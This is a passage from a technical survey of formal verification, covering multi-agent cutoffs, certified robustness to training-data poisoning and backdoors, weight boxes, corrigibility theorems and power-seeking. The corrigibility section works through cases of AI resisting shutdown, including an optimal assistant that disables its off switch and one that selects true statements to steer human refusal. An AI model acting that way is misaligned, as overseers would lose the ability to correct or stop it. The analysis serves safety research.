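The method was applied to robots that move along parallel tracks. Each robot has a position sensor that can be wrong by one place, and halts when the sensor reads 3 or more. It must not halt at position 0 or 1, and must never leave positions 2 to 4 after entering them. Since these requirements concern one robot at a time, checking a single robot proves them for any number. Another requirement was that a halted robot's information must guarantee that every other robot is between positions 2 and 4. This involves two robots, and the tool verified it in less than 0.1 seconds. Checking larger systems directly took 18 seconds for 30 robots and 868 seconds for 60, and the tool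 did not finish within the time limit for 90.

Cutoffs exist for other classes too. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* (Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, 2016) reports a cutoff between 2 and 5, depending on the property, for agents that pass a single token around a ring. If each agent has $|Q|$ states and can check only whether some other agent is in a given state, the cutoff is $|Q|+2$.

### Agents that guard a colony

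*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) considers agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. Ordinary code then determines which actions each agent may take. The paper's example is a game in which a colony needs guards. Each agent starts with a health of 3, can have at most 4, and dies at 0.

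| Action | Change in health |
|---|---|
| Guard | −2 |
| Rest while someone guards | +1 |
| Rest while nobody guards | −3 |

The network takes an agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer can guard or rest, and any other living agent can only rest. The model leaves the volunteer's choice open, so a claim about every run covers every policy for making that choice.

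Two agents cannot both survive three steps. Their best plan is for one to guard first, which leaves them with health of 1 and 4, and then for the other to guard, which leaves both with 2. In the third step, any agent that guards will expire, and if neither guards, both will. Three agents can survive forever by taking turns, if the network lets agents with a health of 3 or 4 volunteer. Their health goes from (3, 3, 3) to (1, 4, 4), (2, 2, 4), (3, 3, 2), (1, 4, 3) and back to (2, 2, 4), where the cycle repeats.

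### One abstract system for every size

In this game, an agent's next state depends on its own state, its own action and the set of actions that the colony performed. If some agents guard and the others rest, that set is {guard, rest}, whether one agent out of three is guarding or forty out of a thousand are. No agent can observe who guarded or how many did.

Kouvaros and colleagues use this to build an abstract system. They keep the $m$ agents that the property mentions and replace all the others with a single "zero-one agent", which records only whether each state is occupied. At the start, the only occupied state is a health of 3. If some of the agents it represents guard and others rest, the occupied states become 1 and 4. If all of them guard, only 1 is occupied. If all of them rest, only 4 is occupied when at least one of the $m$ separate agents guards, and only 0 when none does.

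Every run of a real system with more than $m$ agents has a counterpart in the abstract system. Recording which states the other agents occupy at each step gives this counterpart. The abstract system therefore over-approximates every real system with more than $m$ agents.

It also gives no false alarms over a limited number of steps $b$, because a large enough real system can reproduce any abstract run of that length. In the guarding game, $2^b$ extra agents are enough. An agent has at most two options, so when an abstract run splits a group, half of the agents can take each option, and so after $t$ steps every occupied state contains at least $2^{b-t}$ agents.

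### Checking the colony

The procedure depends on whether the property concerns all runs or only some run. For a property such as "in every run, these $m$ agents are alive after $k$ steps", the tool checks the abstract system, and if the property holds there, it holds for every system with more than $m$ agents. Kouvaros and colleagues also check the system with exactly $m$ agents, but their theorems make this unnecessary. A larger system can always imitate a smaller one by having the extra agents copy an existing agent, so a property of all runs that holds for $m+1$ agents also holds for $m$.

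A property such as "in some run, these two agents are alive after $k$ steps" may become true only when there are enough agents. An emergence threshold is a number of agents such that the property holds in every system with at least that many. To find one, the tool looks for the smallest real system that can match the $m$ separate agents' part of every abstract run up to the time limit. If the property holds in that system, its size is an emergence threshold. If not, there is no threshold. To establish the property for every size, the tool must also check the smaller systems.

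By the copying argument, adding agents can never make a property hold in every run if it didn't already, so thresholds are useful only for properties that need to hold in at least one run. Proving such a property shows that a colony can survive, but not that it will.

Kouvaros and colleagues trained the network with four agents and tested whether any two agents could both survive for two to five steps.

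| Steps | Possible with two agents? | Possible with three? | Time for two agents | Time for three | Time for six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.09 s | 0.13 s | 5.09 s |
| 3 | No | Yes | 1.46 s | 0.30 s | 17.58 s |
| 4 | No | Yes | 5.49 s | 0.52 s | over 1 hour |
| 5 | No | Yes | 61.47 s | 133.28 s | over 1 hour |

For three to five steps, the emergence threshold is three agents. The tool can establish this from the systems with two and three agents, and so avoids the slow checks on larger ones.

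The guarantee that agents survive in every run fails after a single step, because all the volunteers may choose to rest. With the abstract system, the tool found this in 0.66 seconds for two agents and 1.75 seconds for three. Checking the guarantee over more steps was harder. One check for five steps took 37 minutes, and the checks for three and six steps ran out of time, but the run in which everyone rests at the start shows that the guarantee fails in these cases too.

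The network has only two hidden layers of four neurons, and its input is one of five health values. The experiment shows that the method can handle any number of agents, but it provides little evidence about larger networks.

### Anonymous agents cannot take turns safely

*Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction* (Eichler, Jacobs and Weil-Kennedy, 2024) gives a general condition under which it is enough to record which states are occupied. The condition is closely related to the "copycat property", which means that whenever one agent can move from one state to another, any other agents in the first state can follow it. It covers agents that send messages that may get lost, share memory without locks, or check whether any agent is in a given state. For these systems, recording only which states are occupied is an exact abstraction for finite runs of any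 length, so if the agents have finitely many states, safety can be checked without limiting the length of the run.

But copying also makes some safety properties impossible. If one agent can enter the restricted area, a second agent can follow it in a larger system. So the property "no two agents are ever in the area together" holds for every number of agents only if no agent can enter at all. To let agents in one at a time, the system needs something that singles out one of them, such as a lock or a token.

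The difference between one agent and two then matters, so recording only which states are occupied is no longer enough. Esparza reports that safety is still decidable for anonymous agents that share memory with a lock, but in the worst case the algorithm needs memory exponential in the size of the template. If agents can broadcast messages that every agent is certain to receive, the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials.

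The algorithm for broadcasts describes a system by the number of agents in each state and works backwards from the violation. It starts with every description that has at least one agent in the unsafe state. Adding agents to such a description leaves it unsafe, so a finite list of smallest cases represents the whole infinite set. The algorithm then adds the descriptions that can lead to the set in one step, then in two, and so on. A theorem about these sets guarantees that it eventually finds no new descriptions. The system is safe at every size if the final set contains no possible starting point.

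### Dropping the restrictions

Agents are no longer anonymous if they can distinguish their neighbours, and Esparza's row of agents shows that safety then becomes undecidable. Bloem and colleagues report that safety also becomes undecidable for the ring if the token can carry a value. Limiting the shape of the network can restore decidability. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) shows that safety is decidable for agents that communicate in pairs along a tree of limited depth, though deciding it can take an enormous amount of computation.

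Agents that can count cause a milder problem. If the colony needed two guards instead of one, the set {guard, rest} would no longer be enough to determine whether the colony was protected, so the abstract system would have to distinguish one guard from several.

A property that counts agents can also make verification difficult. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) proves that verification is undecidable for a class of algorithms that run in rounds. The formula in the proof requires, among other things, that at most one process visits certain states in each round.

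Eichler and colleagues allow agents of any fixed number of types, since one large template can contain them all. But if each new agent may run its own program, the copying and deletion arguments both fail, because the thousandth agent may do something that no earlier agent could. One remedy is a template that permits every action the interface offers, like the havoc model of an AI in an agent framework. All agents then have the same permitted actions, even if they run different policies.

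Without a time limit, the abstraction can include behaviour that no real system has. Suppose agents start in a waiting room and can never return after they leave. In the abstract system, some agents can leave and others stay at every step, forever, but $n$ real agents can leave at most $n$ times. The liveness property "departures eventually stop" is therefore true for any number of real agents but false in the abstract system. Another reason for the limit is that the model used by Kouvaros and colleagues allows real-valued states, which make verification without a time limit undecidable even for a fixed number of agents.

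### Unlimited time for a fixed number of agents

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) fixes the number of agents but removes the time limit. The agents can have memory, using recurrent neural networks that carry information from one step to the next. The paper proves that no algorithm can settle every such case, and offers methods that may return "unknown".

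To prove that a system always stays safe, they look for an invariant in two ways. One starts with the initial states and adds every state the system can reach, step by step, until a step adds nothing new. The other starts with all conceivable states and repeatedly computes where the system could be one step later, until every remaining state is safe. To refute a claim that something eventually happens, they search for a "lasso", a run that returns to an earlier state without the event having occurred, because the system could repeat that loop for ever.

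The invariant method was tested on a cart that has to balance a pole. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the method proved that the cart's position and the pole's angle would always stay within their limits. Each proof took less than 12 seconds for all four angle limits tested. A network with a single layer of 32 units was harder to verify, and two of its four checks ran out of time after 10,000 seconds. The proofs apply to a simplified model of the cart, in which straight segments replace the curves in the equations of motion.

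The results for unlimited time all involve one agent. Hosseini and colleagues also tested groups of two and four agents, but only with time limits of up to nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the limit. Because each agent in their model can have its own network, and the environment can respond differently to each agent's action, a proof for four agents does not extend to five.

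## Every network that a training run could produce

Hosseini and colleagues take the weights of each neural network as given. Those weights depend on training data, which an attacker may have altered. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 1% of the training examples was enough to cause errors of the attacker's choice. An engineer may therefore want a guarantee that covers every network that training could have produced if someone had altered up to $k$ examples.

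When a network's outputs are actions, such as steering angles, each of these networks is a policy. Their common origin defines the class, which is usually uncountable because an attacker can change a real-valued input in uncountably many ways. Write $M(D)$ for the network that training produces from the dataset $D$, and $\mathcal{T}_k(D)$ for the set of datasets that the attacker could have made from $D$. The goal is to prove that

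$$M(D') \text{ satisfies } P \text{ for every } D' \in \mathcal{T}_k(D).$$

### An interval around every parameter

A network's parameters are its weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts. At each step of ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of $b$ examples and calculates a gradient for each example and parameter. The gradient is the rate at which the network's error on that example grows as the parameter grows. The computer then averages the gradients over the batch and moves the parameter $\theta$ a little in the opposite direction:

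$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gradient and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), which runs alongside this process and maintains an interval $[\theta_L, \theta_U]$ for each parameter. Together, the intervals form a box in the space of all parameters. At the start, every interval contains only the parameter's initial value. Each training step then has four parts:

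1. Bound the network's output on each example, for all parameters in the box. This uses interval arithmetic: if a weight is between 1 and 2 and its input is between 3 and 4, their product is between 3 and 8.
2. Work backwards through the network in the same way to bound each example's gradient.
3. Combine these into a lower bound $\Delta_L$ and an upper bound $\Delta_U$ on the average gradient, assuming the worst about which examples the attacker altered.
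4. Update the interval:

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\,\Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\,\Delta_L.$$

The lower end uses the upper bound on the gradient because training subtracts the gradient.

The third part depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can replace examples with anything at all, a single new example could have an arbitrarily large gradient. Training must then clip every gradient to a range $[-C, C]$. The upper bound on the average is

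$$\Delta_U = \frac{1}{b}\Bigl(\text{sum of the } b-k \text{ largest upper bounds on the original gradients} + kC\Bigr),$$

and the lower bound is the sum of the $b-k$ smallest lower bounds, minus $kC$, divided by $b$. Clipping is unnecessary if the attacker can only delete examples or change each one by a limited amount.

The soundness proof is another induction over steps, showing that the parameters lie in the box after each step for every permitted dataset. This is true at the start because every run begins with the same parameters. If it is true after $t$ steps, the actual average gradient lies between $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$, so the updated parameters lie in the updated box. The final box therefore contains $M(D')$ for every $D'$ in $\mathcal{T}_k(D)$.

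The engineer then checks the property for the whole box. For example, a classifier's prediction is safe from the attacker if the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The box is an over-approximation, so a failed check does not prove that an attack exists.

The theorem assumes that the attacker cannot change the initial parameters, the order of the examples, the learning rate, the batch size or the number of steps. AGT allows for $k$ altered examples in every batch, which covers an attacker who can alter $k$ examples in the whole dataset, even if they all fall into the same batch.

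### One parameter and ten data points

In a simple example, a model has one parameter $\theta$, which is also its prediction. Its ten training points are all in one batch, and each has the label 0.5. The gradient for a point with label $y$ is $\theta - y$, clipped to $[-1, 1]$. The learning rate is 0.1, and an attacker may replace one point.

Replacing a point changes its gradient by at most 2, the width of the clipping range. This changes the average of ten gradients by at most 0.2, so a single step can shift the parameter by at most 0.02 from its value in the clean run.

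Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0. Every gradient in the clean run is then $-0.5$, and $\theta$ moves to 0.05. If the attacker has replaced one point, the other nine gradients still add up to $-4.5$, and the tenth is between $-1$ and 1. The average is between $-0.55$ and $-0.35$, so $\theta$ ends between 0.035 and 0.055.

At the second step, the gradients of the nine original points are also uncertain, because they depend on $\theta$. Each lies between $-0.465$ and $-0.445$. AGT calculates that the average gradient is between $-0.5185$ and $-0.3005$, and that $\theta$ is now between 0.065 and 0.107. The interval for $\theta$ has widened from 0.020 to about 0.042. The altered point accounts for 0.020 of the increase, and the uncertainty about the other nine accounts for the rest.

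The true range after two steps is a little narrower, from 0.067 to 0.105. When $\theta$ is low, the nine original points pull it up more strongly, which keeps the possible values close together. AGT misses this because it combines the lowest $\theta$ with the gradients that belong to the highest $\theta$. If $w_t$ is the width after $t$ steps, then

$$w_{t+1} = 1.09\,w_t + 0.02 \;\text{ in AGT}, \qquad w_{t+1} = 0.91\,w_t + 0.02 \;\text{ in reality}.$$

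After 20 steps, the AGT interval is 1.02 wide, while the true range is only 0.19. No replacement can push the prediction above 0.52 at that point, but AGT's upper bound is 0.94, so AGT cannot prove even a limit of 0.6. The true width never exceeds 0.23, however long training lasts, while AGT's width keeps growing, though clipping eventually limits the growth to 0.2 per step.

### The price of tighter bounds

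Networks with many parameters add further sources of error. AGT picks the worst $k$ examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to alter the same examples for all of them. Errors also accumulate from layer to layer, and Sosnin and colleagues note that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. To get a useful result, the researchers often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Larger batches help because the $k$ altered examples make up a smaller share of each average.

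An exact method avoids most of this error by treating the whole training run as one optimisation problem. The unknowns include the altered data and the parameters after every step. A solver finds the highest and lowest final value of each parameter. Sosnin and colleagues compared the methods on a classifier with 10 parameters, trained on 128 points for 14 steps, where an attacker could flip one label.

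| Method | Total width of the 10 intervals | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Exact equations, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 s |
| Exact equations, whole run | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

The exact method took almost 1,500 times as long as interval arithmetic. The problem was small enough for the researchers to train the classifier 128 times, once for each possible flip, and they found that both ends of every exact interval matched real attacks. The box formed by these intervals was still slightly too large, because it included combinations of parameter values that cannot occur.

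Dividing the run into shorter pieces did not always help. With pieces of seven steps, the exact equations took almost 19 hours and gave a total width of 65.1.

### Certified accuracy on real data

The larger case studies all use intervals, and training with them usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. For classifiers, the result is a certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on the accuracy of every network in the final box.

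| Task | Parameters trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | The bound on the error remains informative even if the attacker can slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch |
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | A classifier that uses 32 features of each image | For a few flipped labels, certified accuracy is higher than with randomised smoothing, an earlier method |
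| Detecting abnormal retinal scans | The last layer of a small image network | With about 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000, certified accuracy falls to the accuracy before this training |
| Predicting steering angles from video | The last layers of a driving network | The bound on the error worsens as the number of altered labels grows |

In the retinal study, the network had already learned from three types of scan, and the new training added a fourth, a rare abnormality called drusen. Half of each batch were drusen scans, so 600 wrong labels made up 20% of the drusen labels. With more than 600 wrong labels, the proof no longer showed that the extra training was worthwhile in the worst case. The same limit was reached when the attacker instead altered about 500 images by just over 0.02 per pixel.

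The researchers also considered backdoors, where the attacker can alter both the training data and the images that the trained network receives. Even without any poisoning, changes of 0.009 to those images brought certified accuracy below 50%.

On MNIST, a method called Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees than AGT in every test. It trains many networks on separate parts of the data and has them vote, so each altered example can affect only one vote. The version in the comparison used 3,000 networks and took about 20 hours, while AGT took a few seconds.

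### Deleted data and private predictions

The same boxes can show how a network would have turned out without certain people's data. Suppose users can ask a company to delete their records. If AGT proves that a prediction would stay the same if any $k$ examples were removed and the network retrained, the company can keep giving that prediction until it has received more than $k$ requests. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a system could stay online this way instead of being retrained at once. But the certificate covers only the predictions, and the network's parameters still depend on the deleted records.

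Differential privacy is a stricter requirement. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, for a chosen $\varepsilon$. One way to achieve this is to add random noise to each prediction. For a yes-or-no prediction, the standard approach is to assume that one person's data could always reverse the answer, and to add enough noise to hide the reversal.

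AGT can show that this is too pessimistic for many predictions. If a prediction stays the same after any $k$ replacements in the training data, a quantity called its smooth sensitivity is at most

$$e^{-\beta k}, \qquad \text{where } \beta \le \varepsilon/6,$$

and the noise only has to be proportional to it. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $k = 15$, this is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, compared with 1 under the pessimistic assumption. In tests on synthetic data, retinal scans and film reviews, the networks stayed nearly as accurate as without noise at values of $\varepsilon$ up to ten times smaller than the standard approach needed. Predictions close to the border between two classes do not benefit, because AGT cannot show that they are stable.

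*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) also uses AGT's boxes, in this case to bound how well a network will perform on new data.

### Every network within a range of weights

AGT computes a box from a training run. One can also start with a box and check whether every network in it is safe. For instance, companies often round a network's weights to save memory. If rounding moves each weight by at most 0.005, a box that extends 0.005 on either side of each weight contains every rounded version. A box can also describe the small errors of analogue chips. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) uses an interval in place of a weight that an attacker might corrupt, then calculates bounds on the network's behaviour.

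*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that exact verification is harder for a box of weights than for one network. If the weights are fixed and the network uses ReLU units, the problem is co-NP-complete, and existing tools solve it by combining linear equations with yes-or-no choices. If the weights can vary, the equations contain products of two unknowns, a weight and the signal it multiplies. The problem is then $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete, or as hard as showing that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. Tarski's method can decide it in principle, but current exact verifiers cannot handle it.

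The problem remains hard even if the widths of the box shrink in proportion to any fixed power of the number of parameters. But Wurm's proof requires some parameters to appear in two places in the network, as in the convolutional layers of image networks. Whether the problem is equally hard when each parameter appears only once is an open question. Sound but incomplete methods such as interval arithmetic are still available.

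*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for the largest box, made up of an interval for each parameter, in which every network meets a requirement such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. The algorithm starts from a trained network that meets the requirement and gradually widens the intervals, with a penalty if the worst network in the box falls short. A separate check then certifies the result. Anyone can later retrain the network on any data with any method, and the guarantee still holds as long as they move each parameter that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

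This can leave little room to learn. In one test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. After training inside the basic box, its accuracy on the second pair was only 20%. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from the second pair to choose which parameters could change, and froze the other 82.5%.

They also trained hate-speech classifiers that use the outputs of commercial language models. The guarantees on the original dataset remained useful after updates on five others, but only the final layer of each classifier could change. In deep networks, the bounds may leave the early layers almost no room to change.

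The requirement in these tests concerns average accuracy, which the researchers estimate from a sample. If the sample contains 10,000 examples that were not used to choose the box, a certified accuracy of 90% on it implies, with 99% confidence, at least 88.5% on the whole population. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning, using a box in which every policy meets the safety requirements of the original task. The guarantee does not cover the new task the policy is learning.

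### Do safe networks have zero volume?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims in Theorem 5.1 that the set of robustly safe ReLU networks has measure zero in parameter space, just as a line has zero area. If this were true, a randomly chosen network would be safe with probability zero.

Yao calls a network robustly safe if no input within a distance $r$ of a permitted input leads to a catastrophic output. The proof uses the safety margin $m(\theta)$, the shortest distance from any permitted input to the boundary where the network's outputs become catastrophic. A network is robustly safe if $m(\theta) \ge r$. Yao assumes that the margin varies continuously with the parameters $\theta$ and that its gradient is generally not zero, so some small change to the parameters will reduce the margin. Yao concludes that there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one, and that the set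 of safe networks therefore has measure zero.

Neither conclusion follows. If a network's margin is greater than $r$, continuity implies that all sufficiently similar networks also have a margin greater than $r$, so the network is surrounded by a small ball of safe networks, which has positive volume. The argument works only for networks whose margin is exactly $r$, which lie on the edge of the safe set. Also, a set can have positive volume even if every point in it has points outside the set arbitrarily close to it. For example, the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 have a total length of 1, although there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to each of them.

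A network with a single ReLU unit is a counterexample to the theorem. Its output is $\max(0,\, wx + c)$, its permitted inputs $x$ are between 0 and 1, and any output above zero counts as catastrophic. If $w$ and $c$ are both between $-2$ and $-1$, then $wx + c$ is at most $-1$ for every permitted input. The output is positive only when $x$ is below $-c/w$, which is at most $-0.5$. Every network in this square of parameters is therefore robustly safe for $r = 0.5$, and the square has an area of 1.

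Yao's own experiment also suggests a positive volume. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the paper's 1% threshold. If such policies had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

According to another theorem in the paper, training will almost never reach the safe set if the set's dimension is more than one lower than the parameter space's. This condition is stronger than measure zero. For example, a flat surface in three-dimensional space has zero volume, but a path can easily cross it.

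Some requirements are met only by a set of parameters with measure zero. If a model must output exactly 0.5 for some input, almost any change to its parameters violates the requirement. A requirement with some tolerance, such as an output between 0.4 and 0.6, does not have this problem. The certified boxes all involve requirements with tolerance, including limits on errors, minimum accuracies and predictions that win by a margin. Where engineers froze part of a network, the box has positive volume only in the space of the parameters that can change.

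Yao also argues that real safety rules depend on context that no training data can fully cover. The proof of Theorem 5.1 does not use this argument. The boxes do not refute it either, because nobody has certified one for a requirement as broad as "avoid harm".

A positive volume can still be extremely small. Suppose each of 1,000 parameters can range from $-1$ to 1 and has a certified interval 0.01 wide. The box then fills about $10^{-2301}$ of the space, so random sampling would never find it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead build the box around a network that already meets the requirement.

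## Every optimal policy of a given objective

A certified box restricts a network's parameters. One can instead restrict policies by their expected score on a numerical objective and ask what all the best ones have in common. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score. Finding an optimal policy may be infeasible, but a proof about all optimal policies does not require finding one.

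### The exchange argument

Suppose the ungated counter runs for 100 steps. The agent earns 1 point for each request of +1, but loses 10 points if the counter is already at 3 or above. If a policy sometimes pushes the counter from 3 to 4, replacing that request with 0 and then repeating the requests the original policy would have made raises the score by 9 points. Later scores don't change, because the counter is at 3 or above in both cases and the penalties are the same. Every optimal policy therefore keeps the counter at 3 or below, even without a gate.

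In general, write $J(\pi)$ for the expected score of a policy and $p(\pi)$ for the probability that it does the bad thing. The argument needs a margin $\Delta > 0$ such that every policy $\pi$ has an alternative $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi) + \Delta\, p(\pi).$$

No policy scores higher than an optimal one, so $p(\pi)$ must be zero for every optimal policy. By the same inequality, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score does the bad thing with probability at most $\varepsilon/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is 9 for the counter.

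### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) restates their criteria. A corrigible agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, and it neither prevents people from pressing the button nor causes them to press it. It ensures that agents it creates are also corrigible, and otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal. Many objectives conflict with these criteria because an agent that is switched off can earn no more reward.

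*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes one way to avoid the conflict. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth $+10$ or $-10$ to the human, and only the human knows which. Acting immediately is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because the human allows the action when it is worth $+10$ and switches the robot off when it is worth $-10$. A robot that maximizes the human's expected payoff will therefore wait.

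*Corrigibility Transformation* notes that this assumes the robot already tries to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. The human must also choose well. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would also be worth 0. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the result weakens if the robot is overconfident about its objective. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), later work on the game shows that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

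### An objective that rewards waiting

Nayebi avoids these assumptions by rewarding the assistant for waiting. In the one-round game, the assistant observes part of the state of the world and sends the human a message. It then either disables the off switch and acts, waits for approval, or switches itself off. If it waits, the human either approves the action or turns the assistant off. The assistant maximises $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, a weighted sum of five parts.

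| Part | What it measures | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for either other move | −1 to 1 | $\alpha_1 = 7$ |
| $U_2$, switch access | Penalty for changing whether the switch works | −1 to 0 | $\alpha_2 = 5$ |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | −1 to 1 | $\alpha_3 = 4$ |
| $U_4$, caution | Penalty for changing what could still be achieved on other goals | −1 to 0 | $\alpha_4 = 3$ |
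| $U_5$, task | Usefulness of the outcome | $-B$ to $B$ | $\alpha_5 = 1$ |

The weights must decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ and satisfy three conditions:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $|c_{\min}|$ is the size of the smallest caution penalty other than zero. The example weights work for $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -1$, since $7 > 6.5$, $4 > 2.5$ and $3 > 2$.

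If the assistant acts without approval or switches itself off, it scores at most $-7 + 4 + 1 = -2$, even if it tells the truth and the task goes perfectly. If it waits, it scores at least $7 - 4 - 3 - 1 = -1$, even if it lies, incurs the full caution penalty and fails at the task. Replacing either move with waiting therefore gains at least 1 point, so no optimal policy makes either move.

In a policy that always waits, replacing a lie with a true statement or silence gains at least 3 points, and replacing a message that incurs a caution penalty with one that avoids it gains at least 1. By Theorem 1, every optimal policy waits, tells the truth, incurs no caution penalty, and otherwise does the task as well as it can. The theorem holds for every human, including one who answers irrationally.

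The last exchange depends on there always being a true message without a penalty. If the approved action has side effects of its own, there may be no wording that removes the penalty. The assistant could then gain by selecting true statements that make the human refuse.

$U_2$ also has a flaw. The switch counts as working in a state if pressing it there leads to the "shutdown region". But Nayebi defines that region to include whatever results from pressing the switch in any state, so even a broken switch counts as working. $U_2$ is therefore zero for every policy. This is another vacuous specification, like the empty list of tool calls in PocketFlow. The theorem still holds because the reward for waiting is enough to stop the assistant from disabling the switch.

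Waiting does not guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves everything, including harmful actions, which a fully corrigible assistant will then carry out.

### Several rounds

In the game with several rounds, the assistant maximises $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where $R_t$ is its five-part score in round $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rounds. Changing one move may now change everything that follows. If $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$, no round's score is larger than $B_{\max}$ in size, so two continuations can differ by at most $2B_{\max}$ per round. Measured in points of the current round, the total is at most

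$$\varepsilon_0 = 2B_{\max}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the exchange to pay off whatever happens later, the gain in the current round must exceed $\varepsilon_0$. Theorem 3 requires this of all three margins:

$$\Delta_1 = 2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5, \quad \Delta_2 = 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5, \quad \Delta_3 = |c_{\min}|\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5.$$

(The printed proof omits a factor from the term for later rounds, namely the probability of a violation. One can restore it, because runs without a violation do not change.)

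Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for $\gamma$ up to $1/3$ when $c_{\min} = -1$. That figure comes from raising $\alpha_4$ alone. Each extra unit of $\alpha_4$ adds 1 to $\Delta_3$ and $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to $\varepsilon_0$, so $\Delta_3$ grows faster if $\gamma < 1/3$. But $\alpha_4$ cannot rise alone for long, because the other weights have to stay above it. Both $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ exceed $\alpha_4$, and the first weight condition makes $\alpha_1$ exceed $1.5\,\alpha_4$. Therefore

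$$B_{\max} > 4.5\,\alpha_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon_0 > 9\,\alpha_4\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Since $\Delta_3$ is less than $\alpha_4$, it can exceed $\varepsilon_0$ only if $\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1/9$, that is, $\gamma < 1/10$. Requiring $\Delta_1$ to exceed $\varepsilon_0$ as well lowers the limit to $1/11$. Weights close to the proportions 2 : 1 : 1 : 1 : 0 allow $\gamma$ to approach this limit, while the example weights work only for $\gamma < 1/41$. At $\gamma = 1/11$, all future rounds together count for a tenth as much as the current one. The theorem therefore covers only agents that almost ignore the future, but reinforcement learning often uses discount factors of 0.9 or more.

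For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests reward clipping, which keeps each round's reward within a fixed range. Clipping only the task reward does not help, because the limit of $1/10$ applies even if the task contributes nothing to the score. Clipping the whole score to the range $[-K, K]$ also shrinks the margins. No exchange can then gain more than $2K$ in one round, and the bound on later rounds is $2K\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the condition fails whenever $\gamma \ge 1/2$.

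A different proof might allow a somewhat larger $\gamma$, but the theorem's conclusion is false for $\gamma = 0.9$. Consider a game of four rounds with a human who would turn the assistant off if asked in the first round, but would approve every later request. Suppose that the moves differ only in their deference scores. By the definition of $U_1$, the assistant scores nothing for deference after shutdown. If it waits in the first round, its total is 1. If it disables the switch, acts, and then waits in every later round, its total is

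$$-1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.439.$$

Every optimal policy therefore disables the switch in the first round to collect rewards for deference later. This happens for every $\gamma$ above $2/3$ if the game is long enough. Raising $\alpha_1$ multiplies both totals by the same factor, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. Continuing to give the deference reward after shutdown would remove this particular incentive to disable the switch.

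### What most reward functions favour

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) keep the environment fixed and vary the objective. They wanted to test the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals will find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli gives a small example based on the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If the player goes right, it can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

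| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Optimal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
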